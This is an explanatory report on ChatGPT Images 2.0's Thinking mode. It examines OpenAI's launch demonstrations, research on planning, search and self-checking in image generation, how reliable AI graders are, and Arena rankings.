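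Developers pay extra for reasoning and research. *Flagship models*, a section of OpenAI's price list, says that OpenAI bills the tokens used by built-in tools at the rates of the language model the developer has chosen. Web pages that the model retrieves also count as input. The charge for reasoning and research on a poster therefore depends on how much text the model retrieves and how long it reasons, and it could easily exceed the price of generating the image if the image is small and low-quality. If the model discards its first image and generates another, the developer pays for both.

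## OpenAI's demonstrations of web research and image sets

OpenAI gave VentureBeat no benchmark results before the launch, according to the outlet's report, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 is here and it does multilingual text*. Early impressions of Thinking mode therefore depended heavily on what OpenAI chose to show. The company demonstrated the mode in a press briefing, in videos and on its launch page. It also held a livestream on April 21. A notice on its forum, *Livestream starting now* (2026), listed Sam Altman and six other presenters.

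Trilogy AI's newsletter article *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Explained* describes the main demonstrations in the livestream. A chatbot probably drafted the article from the captions, since its closing note credits several details to "the livestream caption transcript you pasted in chat". The article is decent evidence of what OpenAI asked the system to do, but much weaker evidence of how well the pictures turned out, because captions can't show whether a character's face stayed the same from page to page.

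### Web research

In one of OpenAI's videos, the researcher Ayaan Haque has Thinking mode research a topic, find merchandise and its prices, and spread the results over several images. Haque is not among the presenters in the forum notice, so the video was presumably separate from the livestream. The demonstration is especially useful because it combines web search and an image set, the two main features that Instant lacks.

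The Free Press Journal describes a similar demonstration, possibly the same one, in which the model browsed OpenAI's online store and made an advertisement for items in stock. PetaPixel reproduces a poster that fits this description. It shows a white jersey, a brown hoodie, a black cap, a keychain, notebooks, two mugs and a green T-shirt, all with OpenAI's "Research & Deployment Co." branding.

A viewer could check such a poster by looking up each item and its price on the store's website, though the prices can be checked only until the store changes them. If the hoodie on the poster matches the real one down to the print, the image model probably received a photograph of it. OpenAI has not confirmed that Thinking can provide the model with one.

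But a company's own store is easy to research, because it has one official price for each item and the presenter can spot a mistake before anyone else sees it. A guide to the best running shoes under €100 is harder to research, because shops give conflicting information, prices differ between countries and some pages are out of date.

Trilogy AI reports that in another search demonstration during the livestream, the presenters had ChatGPT gather reactions to the codename "duct tape" and turn them into a designed image with a working QR code that linked to ChatGPT. OpenAI had used the codename when testing the new model on LM Arena, a public site for comparing AI models.

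If people posted the reactions during the weeks of testing before the April launch, the model's training data, which end in December 2025, can't include them. In that case, ChatGPT must have found them on the web, unless the presenters supplied them. This makes the demonstration better evidence of web search than a poster about the water cycle would be, since the model could draw that from memory.

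Anyone with a phone could test the QR code. Scanning it is a fairly strict test of the drawing, although error correction lets QR codes survive some damage. ChatGPT could also have created the code with ordinary software and given it to the image model to copy. The reactions are harder to check because the code led to ChatGPT and not to the original posts, so a viewer would have to search for each one. Even if every reaction was real, ChatGPT may have picked mostly flattering ones.

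Some of the launch images contain facts that anyone can verify but that the model wouldn't need to search for. One, reproduced by PetaPixel, shows a classroom chalkboard with a proof that adding consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, always gives a perfect square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. The usual visual proof adds an L-shaped border along two sides of a square of dots. Going from n to n + 1 dots per side takes 2n + 1 more dots, which is always the next odd number. The proof is in many textbooks, so the model could have learned it in training. A correct chalkboard is impressive as lettering and layout, but it doesn't show that the system worked out the proof, and PetaPixel doesn't say which mode made the image.

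### The PowerPoint poster

In the press briefing, OpenAI's product lead Adele Li uploaded a complex PowerPoint file about internal product strategies, and Thinking mode turned it into a poster. According to VentureBeat, the system condensed the file's main data, identified the correct logos and kept the style of the original slides.

VentureBeat reports that OpenAI said in its release that Thinking can analyze uploaded materials. The demonstration supports that claim, but it produced a single poster and VentureBeat mentions no web search, so it shows little about research or image sets.

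The journalists could judge whether the poster looked professional and its text was legible. To judge its accuracy, they would have needed to compare it with the slides, which were internal. Omissions would have been particularly hard to notice, because a poster can hold only a small part of a long presentation, and nothing on it would have shown that the model had left out the most important figure. Li was in a much better position than the journalists to notice such an omission.

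VentureBeat's account is also one outlet's paraphrase, and it appears in the same article as the doubtful claim about "O-series" reasoning. "Identified the correct logos" could mean that the model copied logos from the slides, which is fairly easy, or that it worked out which companies the slides were about and drew their logos itself.

### Manga, magazines and campaigns

The best-documented image set from the launch is a three-page manga. In the livestream, OpenAI's presenters gave Thinking mode a selfie and one prompt, and it returned pages with recurring characters and a continuous story. OpenAI also promised manga pages "with recurring characters and evolving storylines", as quoted in *OpenAI Unveils New Image Generator to Usher in an AI Slop ‘Renaissance’*.

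Because the manga starts from a selfie, viewers can check the character against a photograph as well as against the other pages. But a few lines, a hairstyle and a pair of glasses are often enough to make a manga character recognizable, and most manga is black and white, so colors can't change between pages. Realistic photographs of the same person would probably be harder to keep consistent, since people notice small changes in a real face.

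VentureBeat describes another set, a three-page educational visual with quizzes, and found that the instruction flowed consistently from page to page. A teacher would also want to know whether the pages answer the quiz questions correctly.

Gabriel Goh used Instant mode to turn a team photo into a magazine cover, which Trilogy AI calls the fastest demonstration of the livestream. A good cover therefore doesn't show what Thinking mode adds. OpenAI said Thinking could produce whole magazine pages from one simple prompt.

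There is less evidence that the model can produce campaigns in several formats. OpenAI said in its press briefing that Images 2.0 could create marketing assets in various sizes, according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT’s new Images 2.0 model is surprisingly good at generating text*. But the advertisements that PetaPixel reproduces, for a matcha café in Brooklyn Heights and for a stay in a hanok (a traditional Korean house), each appear in only one format. They show that the model can make an attractive advertisement, but not whether it can keep the same glass of matcha and the same wording when changing a tall poster to a wide banner.

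The Next Web and PetaPixel suggest storyboards as a use. This is a reasonable extension of the manga demonstration, since a storyboard also needs the same characters in successive scenes, but it demands more control over camera angles and positions. If an actor leaves through a door on the left, for example, the next frame has to be consistent with that.

The Decoder also lists design plans for different rooms in a house among OpenAI's proposed uses. VentureBeat describes a related sample, a furnishing concept in the "Japandi" style (a mix of Japanese and Scandinavian design) with a floor plan, a color palette, a list of materials and pictures for inspiration. The reporter was impressed that everything followed a single aesthetic. A stricter check would compare the pictures with the floor plan, including the number of windows, because a room can look right and still be impossible to build.

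### What "up to eight" promises

At launch, OpenAI promised that a single request would produce a set of images that share characters and objects and build on one another. Li called the old routine of prompting for each image separately "cumbersome".

Eight images is the maximum, so a request for a comic may return three pages. A 12-page picture book would need at least two requests, and OpenAI promises continuity only among images from the same request. Continuing in the same chat or uploading an earlier page as a reference should help keep the later pages consistent.

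Continuity allows some details to change. A character may put on a coat in the third image, but should still be wearing it in the fourth unless the story gives a reason to take it off. For a campaign, the important things to keep consistent are the product, the logo and the price. OpenAI has not defined how much variation it would count as a failure.

Eight unrelated variants would be much easier to make than a set. If a user wants eight ideas for a cat logo, the cats can all look different, and probably should. The user will keep only one. In a set, the user needs every image, so one bad image can spoil the whole result.

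A single image divided into eight panels is different from a set of eight images, but the launch material makes the two easy to confuse. Marketing Edge, a Nigerian marketing publication, mentions "eight-panel character sheets" on OpenAI's launch page. In the livestream, the presenters asked for eight summer outfits based on a portrait. The result was probably one picture showing all eight, because Trilogy AI calls it a "sheet" and gives it as an example of a quick job that suits Instant. The presenters also gave the model a bakery's poster and got a grid of logo ideas. TechCrunch's mention of "multi-paneled comic strips" could refer to either kind of result, because one page of a comic usually has several panels.

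Keeping a character consistent is probably easier within one picture than across separate images, because the image model draws all the panels together. With separate images, ChatGPT has to carry the character's appearance from one to the next through words or reference pictures. A consistent eight-panel sheet is therefore weak evidence that a set of eight images will be consistent.

Separate images have practical advantages, however. If a sheet 2,000 pixels wide holds eight panels in two rows of four, each panel is only about 500 pixels wide, which leaves few pixels for small text. Separate images can each use the full resolution. They can also have different shapes, which a campaign needs, and a user can redo one without risking changes to the others.

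The outfit demonstration also showed how users can build on earlier images across prompts. After seeing the eight outfits, the presenters chose one and asked for a fashion editorial with a main photograph, other views and details of the clothes. When ChatGPT creates an image set from one prompt, it makes such choices itself, and the user sees them only when the images arrive.

### How much a successful demonstration proves

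A gallery of chosen results is weak evidence of how often the system fails. If Thinking mode produced a usable set only once in five attempts, ten attempts would still give OpenAI at least one usable set to publish about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Viewers could not tell from the gallery whether the success rate was 20% or 95%.

A live demonstration is better evidence, because the presenter can't discard a bad result. If the system succeeded only one time in five, Li's poster would probably have failed in front of the journalists. But Li could have rehearsed with the same file and chosen it because it worked. Even without rehearsal, a system that fails half the time would have an even chance of passing a single live test.

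Measuring a failure rate would require choosing many prompts in advance and counting every result. Even 20 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

The launch examples are especially uninformative about long sets. The manga and the educational visual from the livestream each had three pages. Engadget's reporter got four pages in a preview, and page labels on OpenAI's launch page also run from 1 to 4. If each new image has a 95% chance of keeping the characters consistent, a three-page comic, which has two pages after the first, will be consistent about 90% of the time. An eight-page comic, which has seven, will be consistent only about 70% of the time.

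The 95% figure is invented, and the real pattern could be better or worse. If ChatGPT compares every page with the original selfie, the eighth page might be as faithful as the second. If it works only from the previous page, small changes could add up, and by the eighth page the character might look like a similar but different person. OpenAI has published no figures that would show which happens.

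OpenAI has also published no count of correct and incorrect facts in images based on web search. In one outside check, *OpenAI Beefs Up ChatGPT's Image Generation Model* found the weather details in a generated infographic accurate. Weather is a good test of search because the right answer changes every day, but one infographic is not enough to estimate an error rate.

Videos can also hide the longer wait in Thinking mode. VentureBeat thought an extra minute would be worthwhile for professionals, who might otherwise spend hours on the design. That is probably true if the first set is usable, but less clear if they need five attempts to get a usable one.

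### A worked example

The running club might want a set like Haque's, with research, merchandise and prices. A member uploads a drawing of the club's mascot, a hare in a green vest, gives ChatGPT the club's web address and writes, "Make a set of posts that gets newcomers ready for our next race and shows what they can buy." OpenAI has said Thinking can search, plan and return several matching images. The choices in this example are reconstructed.

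The prompt contains almost none of the facts the posts need. The reasoning model would have to infer that newcomers need the date, start time, distance and meeting point, and that a merchandise post needs products and prices (reconstructed).

It then searches the club's website (the choice of pages is reconstructed). The event page might give a distance of 10 km and a 9:30 start at the town hall, and the shop might sell a shirt for €28, or €22 for members, and a cap for €15.

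Next, the model divides the material into images. It could use as many as eight, but five are enough (reconstructed):

| Image | Content | Facts to get right | What must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hare at the start line | Date, 9:30 start, town hall | The uploaded drawing |
| 2 | A map of the route | 10 km, street names | The starting point in image 1 |
| 3 | The hare packing a bag | What runners need to bring | The hare in image 1 |
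| 4 | The shirt and cap on sale | €28 and €15 | The real products |
| 5 | The hare at the finish, wearing the shirt | Where the race ends | The shirt in image 4 and the route in image 2 |

The reasoning model sends instructions for each image to gpt-image-2, perhaps with the mascot drawing and the earlier images as references (reconstructed). If all goes well, the member gets five posts with the same hare, and in the fifth post the hare wears the shirt shown in the fourth.

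Errors could arise at several points. For example, the search might find last year's shop page, where the shirt cost €24. The post would then show a price that is out of date, although it comes from the club's own website. To catch this, the member has to open the current shop page.

The model could also find the right page and misread it, for example by taking the members' price of €22 as the price for everyone. This mistake is easy to miss because €22 does appear on the page, and only the words next to it show that newcomers pay €28.

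Finally, gpt-image-2 might draw "€82" or put the shirt's price under the cap. The member can spot these mistakes by looking closely. The route map is riskier because, if the model has only a list of streets, it may draw a convincing map with a turn in the wrong place, and newcomers are the least likely to notice.

Consistency can make a mistake look more believable. If the plan contains the wrong start time, the first and last posts could both show it, and a reader who compares them will find that they agree. The member could reduce this risk by asking ChatGPT for the facts and links as text and correcting them before requesting the images.

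The right fix depends on where the error came from. If the model drew "€82" instead of "€28", editing the fourth image is enough. If the price came from last year's page, the member should also check the date in the first image, because it may be last year's too.

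## Experiments on planning, searching and checking in image generation

No published study appears to have compared ChatGPT's Instant and Thinking modes on the same prompts. The closest experiments, from October and November 2026, used OpenAI's image models outside ChatGPT and added a reasoning model, a search tool or a checking step. Their results are good evidence on whether such steps can help an image model as strong as OpenAI's, but weaker evidence on how much OpenAI's own steps help.

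None of the four most important studies used ChatGPT's own modes. *GenDAG* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared gpt-image-2 alone with gpt-image-2 controlled by an agent, a language model that plans a task and calls tools to carry it out. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) used language models to rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst. *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested web search with requests about things that had been in the news for only a few days. *WorldCast* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested sequences of images, with and without inspection and redrawing.

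| Study | OpenAI image model | Added reasoning or search | Access route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | gpt-image-2 | None, or an agent run by Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Direct generation |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | None, or prompts rewritten by a language model | Direct generation |
| Li and colleagues | gpt-image-2 | Built-in web search | Official API |
| Yan and colleagues | gpt-image-2; GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | GPT-5.5; GPT-6 Astra | Responses API, plus Codex for the redrawing tests |

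### An agent added to gpt-image-2

GenDAG, an agent built by Bai and colleagues, first judges whether a request leaves out knowledge needed to draw it. It lists what is missing and picks operations to fill the gaps, such as a text search, an image search or a reasoning step. It then writes a plan that specifies which results each operation receives, and a program checks the plan for faulty connections. After the image model draws, the agent checks the picture with yes/no questions. If any checks fail, it revises the prompt and draws again, and it returns the version that passes the most checks.

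One test prompt described what a thaw had left on a lawn, including a scarf on the fence and three stones in a puddle, and asked the model to draw the earlier scene. On its own, gpt-image-2 worked out that there had been a snowman, but it added a fourth stone and left a second scarf on the fence. Bai and colleagues think the model inferred the snowman through built-in reasoning. If so, even the "without agent" condition includes some reasoning.

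The experiments used five benchmarks, run with both gpt-image-2 and Qwen-Image-2.1, an open image model. On each benchmark, the same AI grader scored every system's pictures from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | What it tests | gpt-image-2 alone | With agent | Qwen-Image-2.1 alone | With agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | World knowledge | 82.60 | 89.30 | 45.90 | 88.70 |
| GenEval2 | Combining objects and attributes | 81.04 | 84.12 | 15.00 | 79.53 |
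| T2I-CoReBench | Combination and reasoning | 84.13 | 91.60 | 64.13 | 89.32 |
| Mind-Bench | Knowledge and reasoning, with some editing | 51.00 | 54.60 | 6.40 | 48.20 |
| AgentGen-Bench | Knowledge-heavy pictures with text | 73.52 | 68.75 | 33.07 | 57.67 |

The agent raised gpt-image-2's score on four benchmarks and lowered it on the fifth. On T2I-CoReBench, nearly all of the improvement came from reasoning tasks, where the average rose from 78.74 to 89.52 and the logical reasoning score rose from 69.70 to 97.86. The average for tasks that spell out what to combine rose only from 94.90 to 95.76. Text rendering fell slightly, from 99.39 to 99.16, and an agent has little room to improve it when the model already draws legible letters and the prompt supplies the words.

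The drop on AgentGen-Bench is awkward because knowledge-heavy pictures with text are close to what OpenAI advertises Thinking for. The agent may have given gpt-image-2 worse facts than it already had, or so many instructions that some got lost. GenDAG may also be poorly suited to this benchmark. With Qwen-Image-2.1, a simple prompt enhancer scored 59.28 on it, slightly better than the full agent.

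The experiment also changed several things at once. The agent could plan, search, check and redraw, and it could make six or more drawings for one request, while gpt-image-2 alone usually got one attempt. A higher score therefore doesn't show which step helped.

### Written planning before drawing

In the simplest form of planning, a language model reads the request, works out what it implies and states this in a new prompt, which the image model then draws from. Hu and colleagues isolated this step with an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one component and keeps the rest the same.

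The benchmark has 801 prompts, each with at least one strict requirement that a grader can verify by looking. One asks for 23 dice that sum to 131. A language model can choose the numbers beforehand, so the image model doesn't have to choose them as it draws. Twenty-three sixes make 138, so changing seven of them to fives gives 131. The rewritten prompt could then ask for sixteen sixes and seven fives, and the image model would have to count dice but not do arithmetic.

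Hu and colleagues first gave GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst the original prompts, and it met every strict requirement in 14.9% of the tasks they scored. When GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI reasoning model, rewrote the prompts, that share rose to 33.0% with the same image model and grader.

The improvement apparently came from the quality of the rewriter's work, not simply from rewriting the prompts or making them longer or more detailed. When Hu and colleagues tried a weaker rewriter, PromptEnhancer-32B, its prompts scored 15.1%, only 0.2 points above the baseline.

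| Type of task | Original prompt | Rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden computation, such as the dice | 6.5% | 55.8% |
| Text that must follow rules | 30.4% | 62.2% |
| Consistency between distant parts of a picture | 9.8% | 27.2% |
| Physical consistency | 8.1% | 25.0% |
| World knowledge | 6.8% | 17.8% |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 18.4% | 12.5% |
| All nine types | 14.9% | 33.0% |

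With about 800 prompts, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than four or five points, so the overall gain is real. Each type has only about 90 prompts, though, and a six-point difference could easily be chance at that size, so the drop in spatial reasoning may not be real. Still, there is no sign that a written plan helps with perspective or unfolded 3D shapes, which fits OpenAI's warning about Rubik's Cubes and angled surfaces.

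About half of the overall gain came from hidden computation and text. The gain on text seems to conflict with T2I-CoReBench, where an agent did not improve text rendering, but the tasks differ. One GenOlympiad prompt requires twelve rhyming lines that all end in "-ation", which a planner can compose before the image model renders them.

*Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) gives a reason why a separate planner is useful. It tested image models and language models on reasoning problems, with the image models writing out their solutions inside a picture and the language models answering in text. The language models did much better. Some image models wrote clear text that contained wrong steps.

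A plan is useful only if the image model can follow it. *Thinking in Pictures* tested this with 200 visual puzzles, such as completing a pattern, in which the correct answer is itself an image. The language model Qwen3.5 wrote one set of answers, which was given to two image models. Emu3.5-Image scored 13.4 points higher with these answers than when it drew without them, while Qwen-Image-Edit scored 0.9 points lower. Even verified correct answers raised Qwen-Image-Edit's score by only 1.8 points, too little to rule out chance.

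Hu and colleagues found a related limit when they had GPT-6 Astra draw with code instead of an image model. It wrote a web page that displayed the picture, and met all the requirements in 40.5% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-Image-2.5 did so in 33.0%, though Sol is a weaker language model than Astra. Code can place each of 23 dice at an exact position, but an AI grader rated the appearance of the coded pictures lower, at 4.61 out of 10 against 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

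Pairing OpenAI's image model with a reasoning model can change whether it outscores a competitor. On GenOlympiad, GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9% and Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 23.9% when both drew from the original prompts, but GPT-Image-2.5 led when it had GPT-5.6 Sol as its planner. On a benchmark by Yan and colleagues, GPT-Image-2.5 scored 72.8 with GPT-6 Astra as its partner. Nano Banana Pro scored 42.8 without GPT-6 Astra and 61.2 with it.

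A better planner doesn't always help much, though. Replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 as the planner for gpt-image-2 raised the overall score only marginally and lowered the score for physical simulation. If ChatGPT behaves similarly, its move from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-6 Sol may have improved its images less than its text.

Earlier benchmarks are now too easy to measure much of how models plan, search and check. WISE, from 2025, tests whether a model can turn an indirect description into the right picture. A typical prompt from benchmarks of that period asks for Einstein's favorite musical instrument. The top score on GenEval was 0.61 when it started in 2023, and recent models reach about 0.90. Harder tests have replaced these benchmarks, including GenOlympiad for strict requirements, Li and colleagues' Savanna for new subjects, and WorldCast for sequences. Early agents could only rewrite a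 prompt using the model's existing knowledge, but many 2026 systems also search the web and inspect the resulting image.

### Facts and reference pictures from the web

Search systems for image generation look for pictures as well as text, because words can't fully describe something like a new shoe's design. *Gen-Searcher* (2026) trained an agent to search in several steps, read pages, and give the image model a prompt with reference images. *ToolArtist* (2026) tells its agent to do much the same, and also to review the finished picture and draw again with different references if necessary.

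Li and colleagues tested the hard case of subjects only days old. Their benchmark, Savanna, has 500 prompts about things such as new football kits, film costumes and product packaging, all from news in July 2026. Search engines may have few pictures of a new kit, and often show last season's beside it. For each prompt, the researchers kept a photograph of the correct subject as the reference for grading.

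Their own agent, Ranger-8B, handles this in three stages. It first reads about the subject. In one example, it finds in an official release that a redesigned soft drink bottle has a black cap and a new label. It then searches for images and rejects those that don't fit these facts or that come from a page about another version. Lastly, it crops a group photo to just the bottle, so that the image model doesn't copy the cans next to it.

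gpt-image-2, with the API's built-in web search, scored 26.4 out of 100. That is worse than it sounds. The score gives 80 points for drawing the right subject and 20 for the rest of the scene, so a picture with the wrong shoes in the right hallway can earn 20. If gpt-image-2 got 90% of the scene details right, it earned 18 points from those and only 8.4 of the 80 for the subject.

The result doesn't show how much the search helped, because Li and colleagues did not run gpt-image-2 without it. If the API's search returns only text, as one forum user suspected, gpt-image-2 had to draw each new football kit from a description.

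The experiment with Nano Banana Pro is more informative because the image model stayed the same and its references changed. The model scored 26.1 with its own search and 58.9 with prompts and pictures from Ranger-8B. On 102 prompts where Ranger-8B had cropped a reference, Li and colleagues found that using the crop instead of the full photograph raised Nano Banana Pro's score for the subject by 3.8 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from finding the right picture, and cropping it added a little more.

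Finding a correct reference image is still hard for the strongest models. An agent built on GPT-6 Astra found one for 51.5% of the prompts, while Ranger-8B, a far smaller model that Li and colleagues had trained for this task on about 15,000 examples, found one for 67.2%. The researchers chose prompts for which at least half of the image search results showed the wrong thing, so users who ask for something well known, such as a famous bridge, should get much better results.

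Waiting also helps a little. Li and colleagues followed 50 new subjects and found that the first eight image results included a correct picture in 68% of searches within a day of release and in 80% a week later.

*Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) criticizes systems that search for every prompt, even when the image model already knows the subject. It trains the agent and the image model together, so that the agent relearns when to search each time the image model improves. In ChatGPT, a reasoning model that learned the weaknesses of gpt-image-2 might search too often, or in the wrong cases, when paired with Images 2.6.

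These results concern a subject's appearance, and there is less evidence on whether the facts in an infographic are correct. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) tested gpt-image-2 with a short request to research a drug design method and make a detailed infographic about it. The result looked professional, but it was a single image with nothing to compare it to. KnowGen, a benchmark of 630 prompts that accompanied Gen-Searcher, scores the accuracy of text in images. Li and colleagues report KnowGen results for OpenAI's two previous image models, but not for gpt-image-2.

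### Checking an image and redrawing it

A checking system shows the finished picture to a model that can interpret images, lists the errors and asks the image model for a correction. The correction can fix one error and cause another, so *Seeing is Believing* (2026) accepts a revised prompt only if the new picture no longer has the original error, still includes everything the user asked for and has no new errors.

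The best evidence for OpenAI's models comes from Yan and colleagues. Each of their 320 tasks requires a series of pictures showing how a situation develops, such as a robot moving four oranges into bowls one at a time. The baseline was GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst with GPT-6 Astra in the Responses API, with no instruction to inspect and revise. When GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex with instructions to inspect its pictures and redraw them where needed, the average score rose from 72.8 to 80.2.

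The improvement is much larger than the usual variation between runs. When Yan and colleagues repeated the baseline three times, the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.39 points. But the added checking may not explain all of the improvement, because the baseline ran in the Responses API and the loop ran in Codex, which may also handle the task differently.

Extra attempts also help by themselves. If each drawing has a 60% chance of being right, at least one of three will be right 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³), and a perfect checker will pick it out even if its advice never improves a drawing. To find out whether the advice helps, researchers would have to compare the loop with a system that draws equally often and picks the best result.

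Scores for physical simulation rose by 16.6 points, but scores for tasks with visual cues, such as following a route marked on a floor plan, fell by 7.2 points. The agent presumably made some pictures worse when it tried to correct them.

In a second version, GPT-6 Astra also had to build a simulation or sketch in code before drawing. This raised the overall score slightly, to 82.4, and helped most on tasks that involved working out the steps toward a goal shown in a picture. This version could take more than an hour, which is longer than most ChatGPT users would want to wait for a poster.

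Training the checker can raise scores more than adding an untrained one. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) tested a check-and-redraw system with Qwen-Image-2512 on GenEval2. Direct drawing scored 29.0. Adding an untrained language model to manage checking and redrawing raised the score to 49.7, and training that model raised it to 84.3.

Two smaller results differ on whether extra checking helps. *PRISM* (2026), which revises the prompt based on the generated picture, found that a second round of feedback helped further, especially when the first picture was poor. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) reports that the open editor Step1X-Edit scored 14.1 with thinking and 13.1 with both thinking and reflection. The one-point difference may be chance, but reflection gave no clear benefit.

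An agent that checks its own work can also approve its own mistakes. Bai and colleagues ran the snowman prompt through another agent, GEMS, which put one scarf on the snowman and planned a second for the fence. One of its checks was whether there was a red scarf on the fence post, so the picture passed with both scarves. GenDAG avoids this by writing its questions from the same inferred scene that guides the drawing, but if it infers the wrong scene, the questions will be wrong too.

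### Keeping characters consistent across a set

When a character appears in several pictures, its face commonly changes subtly from frame to frame, which *LCG* (2026) calls identity drift. It is also common for one character to take on features of another. Systems try to prevent both problems by giving the image model a reference picture, the earlier images or a fixed written description.

Yan and colleagues compared two ways of making a sequence of images. In the first, GPT-6 Astra directs GPT-Image-2.5 to draw each step as a separate picture. In the second, the image model draws all the steps at once in a grid, which the researchers cut into pieces for grading. The separate pictures scored 72.8 and the grids 50.1.

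A grid should make it easier to keep objects, characters and backgrounds the same, but this consistency makes up only a fifth of the score. The rest measures whether the pictures show the right steps and whether each step follows from the last. Losing all visual consistency would lower the score by at most 20 points, but the grids' score fell by 22.7, so some of the drop must have come from wrong or impossible steps. For tasks with logical rules, the score fell from 74.3 to 23.0. Grids might still keep a character's face more consistent.

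The advantage of separate pictures also depends on the system. Nano Banana Pro without GPT-6 scored 42.8 with separate pictures and 40.6 with grids.

Errors can build up over a sequence. On WorldCast's 195 four-step tasks, the open model SenseNova-U1 got 42.6% of first steps right but only 27.2% of fourth steps. Nano Banana Pro fell from 67.7% to 48.7% on its own, and from 82.6% to 76.4% when GPT-6 Astra directed it. GPT-Image-2.5 stayed fairly stable. These results are encouraging for Thinking mode, but WorldCast tasks average about four pictures, half of OpenAI's maximum of eight.

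gpt-image-2 also did well on other benchmarks of related tasks. It had the highest average score in *Can Image Models Imagine Time?* (2026), with 7.86 to Nano Banana 2's 7.45 across 750 motion sheets, which show the stages of a movement. It also led *MDMR-Bench* (2026), whose 2,390 tasks require a model to combine several reference images. Models in that benchmark were better at putting given people or objects together than at transferring fine details or changing infographics. Neither benchmark measures what reasoning adds to a set of eight pictures.

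Researchers measure consistency in several ways, each with its own blind spots:

- *DynaVieW* (2026) asks an AI grader whether the pictures of a character show the same one, and reports the share of "yes" answers. This is easy to understand, but it treats a slightly different nose and a different person alike.
- *How Long Can Unified Multimodal Models Generate Images Reliably?* (2026) has the grader rate the character's identity from 1 to 10. The grader must ignore clothing unless it is a uniform, so a child whose green coat turns red could still get a 10. For a picture book, that would be a serious mistake.
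- *MSVBench* (2026) turns each face into a list of numbers and measures how far apart the lists are. It uses different software for realistic and animated faces, and has an AI grader rate the clothes separately.

A set of eight pictures contains 28 pairs. A grader that compares only neighboring pictures can miss a face that changes slightly from one picture to the next, so Yan and colleagues tell their grader to compare distant pictures as well.

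### How automatic graders err

Almost all the scores above come from AI graders, because having people grade thousands of pictures would be too slow and expensive. The graders make some of the same mistakes as the systems they grade. For example, if a model can't reliably draw 35 objects, its grader may not be able to count them reliably either.

Hu and colleagues reduce this problem by making the grader mark its evidence before answering. For the dice, it draws a box around each one and records the number on top. An ordinary program then counts the boxes and adds up the numbers. On 117 questions of this kind, the grader's answers matched the human majority 68.4% of the time when it answered directly and 91.5% when it had to mark the evidence first.

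The researchers leave a picture out of the score when the grader can't mark the evidence. This happens more often with weaker image models, whose pictures may be too muddled to mark. If many of those pictures were wrong, leaving them out raises the weaker systems' scores, so the benefit of planning could be somewhat larger than 18 points.

AI graders have particular trouble with people. *MultiBind* (2026) tested how well different measures match human judgments of whether a face is still the same, on a scale where 1 means matches and mismatches are perfectly separated and 0.5 is guessing. Specialized face measurement scored 0.87, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.78 and GPT-5.2 0.74. The two AI graders did worse, at 0.69 and 0.61, when the question was whether one person had taken on another's face. A group scene may therefore contain swapped faces even if a general AI grader gives it a high consistency score.

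Similarity to a correct picture is an even poorer guide when the task involves reasoning. For example, a maze with the wrong path drawn through it looks much like the same maze with the right path. In *Thinking in Pictures*, a video model called VBVR-Wan2.2 came closest to the reference images on three of the four automatic similarity measures, but it scored only 21.6 out of 100 on a rubric that mainly rewarded correct reasoning.

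Scores also depend on how strict the grader is. Yan and colleagues had three AI models grade the same pictures, and one consistently gave higher scores than the others. The ranking of the systems stayed largely the same, so comparing systems within one benchmark is fairly safe. However, a score of 72.8 on WorldCast can't be compared with a score of 33.0 on GenOlympiad.

A grader's agreement with people can look stronger than it is. Yan and colleagues report a correlation of at least 0.97 between their grader and six human experts, but this compares the average win rates of only five systems. On individual comparisons where the experts had a clear favorite, the grader picked the same winner at least 86% of the time. That is good enough for averages over 320 tasks, but not for deciding whether a single poster is correct.

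### How far the results carry over to ChatGPT

Open systems are useful because researchers can change one part at a time, but the size of a gain depends heavily on the image model. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, the same agent raised Qwen-Image-2.1's WISE score by 42.8 points and gpt-image-2's by only 6.7. Qwen-Image-2.1's greater room to improve explains only part of this difference, since the agent closed about 79% of its gap to a perfect score and only about 39% of gpt-image-2's. A large gain in a paper about open image models is therefore poor evidence of a large gain in ChatGPT.

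The baseline probably differs too. In most of these experiments, "without reasoning" means that the user's words went straight to the image model, whereas in Instant a language model very likely writes the prompt first. If that model can work out the dice, Instant already gets some of the benefit that Hu and colleagues measured, and Thinking adds less than 18 points on such tasks. But the weak result for PromptEnhancer-32B suggests that a quick rewrite may add nothing. GPT-5.3 Instant was probably better at rewriting prompts than PromptEnhancer-32B, but nobody has published a test.

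OpenAI could also do better than these reconstructions because it can train its reasoning model to work with its own image model. *Look Back to Move Forward* suggests that such training can help more than the checking procedure itself. If Thinking passes web pictures to the image model, that would help with the new shoes and football kits that gpt-image-2 mostly failed to draw through the API.

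## Blind votes, press trials and user reports

Far more people have judged OpenAI's image models by voting than by running experiments. On Arena, the public site where OpenAI tested gpt-image-2 before release, visitors see two images made from the same prompt, without the models' names, and pick the better one. By September 9, gpt-image-2 had received 78,731 votes on the site's text-to-image ranking, according to The Rundown AI. Although the votes are strong evidence of which pictures people like, they are of little use for judging Thinking mode, because Arena almost certainly ranked the image model without it.

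### The launch score on Arena

The Next Web reported that gpt-image-2 led every image ranking on Arena within 12 hours of its launch. It scored 1,512 in the text-to-image ranking, 242 points more than Google's Nano Banana 2 with web search. Arena called this the largest gap it had seen. The top models had been much closer before the launch. According to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, Nano Banana 2 led at one point in the preceding months with 1,280, followed by OpenAI's previous model with 1,248 and Nano Banana Pro with 1,238.

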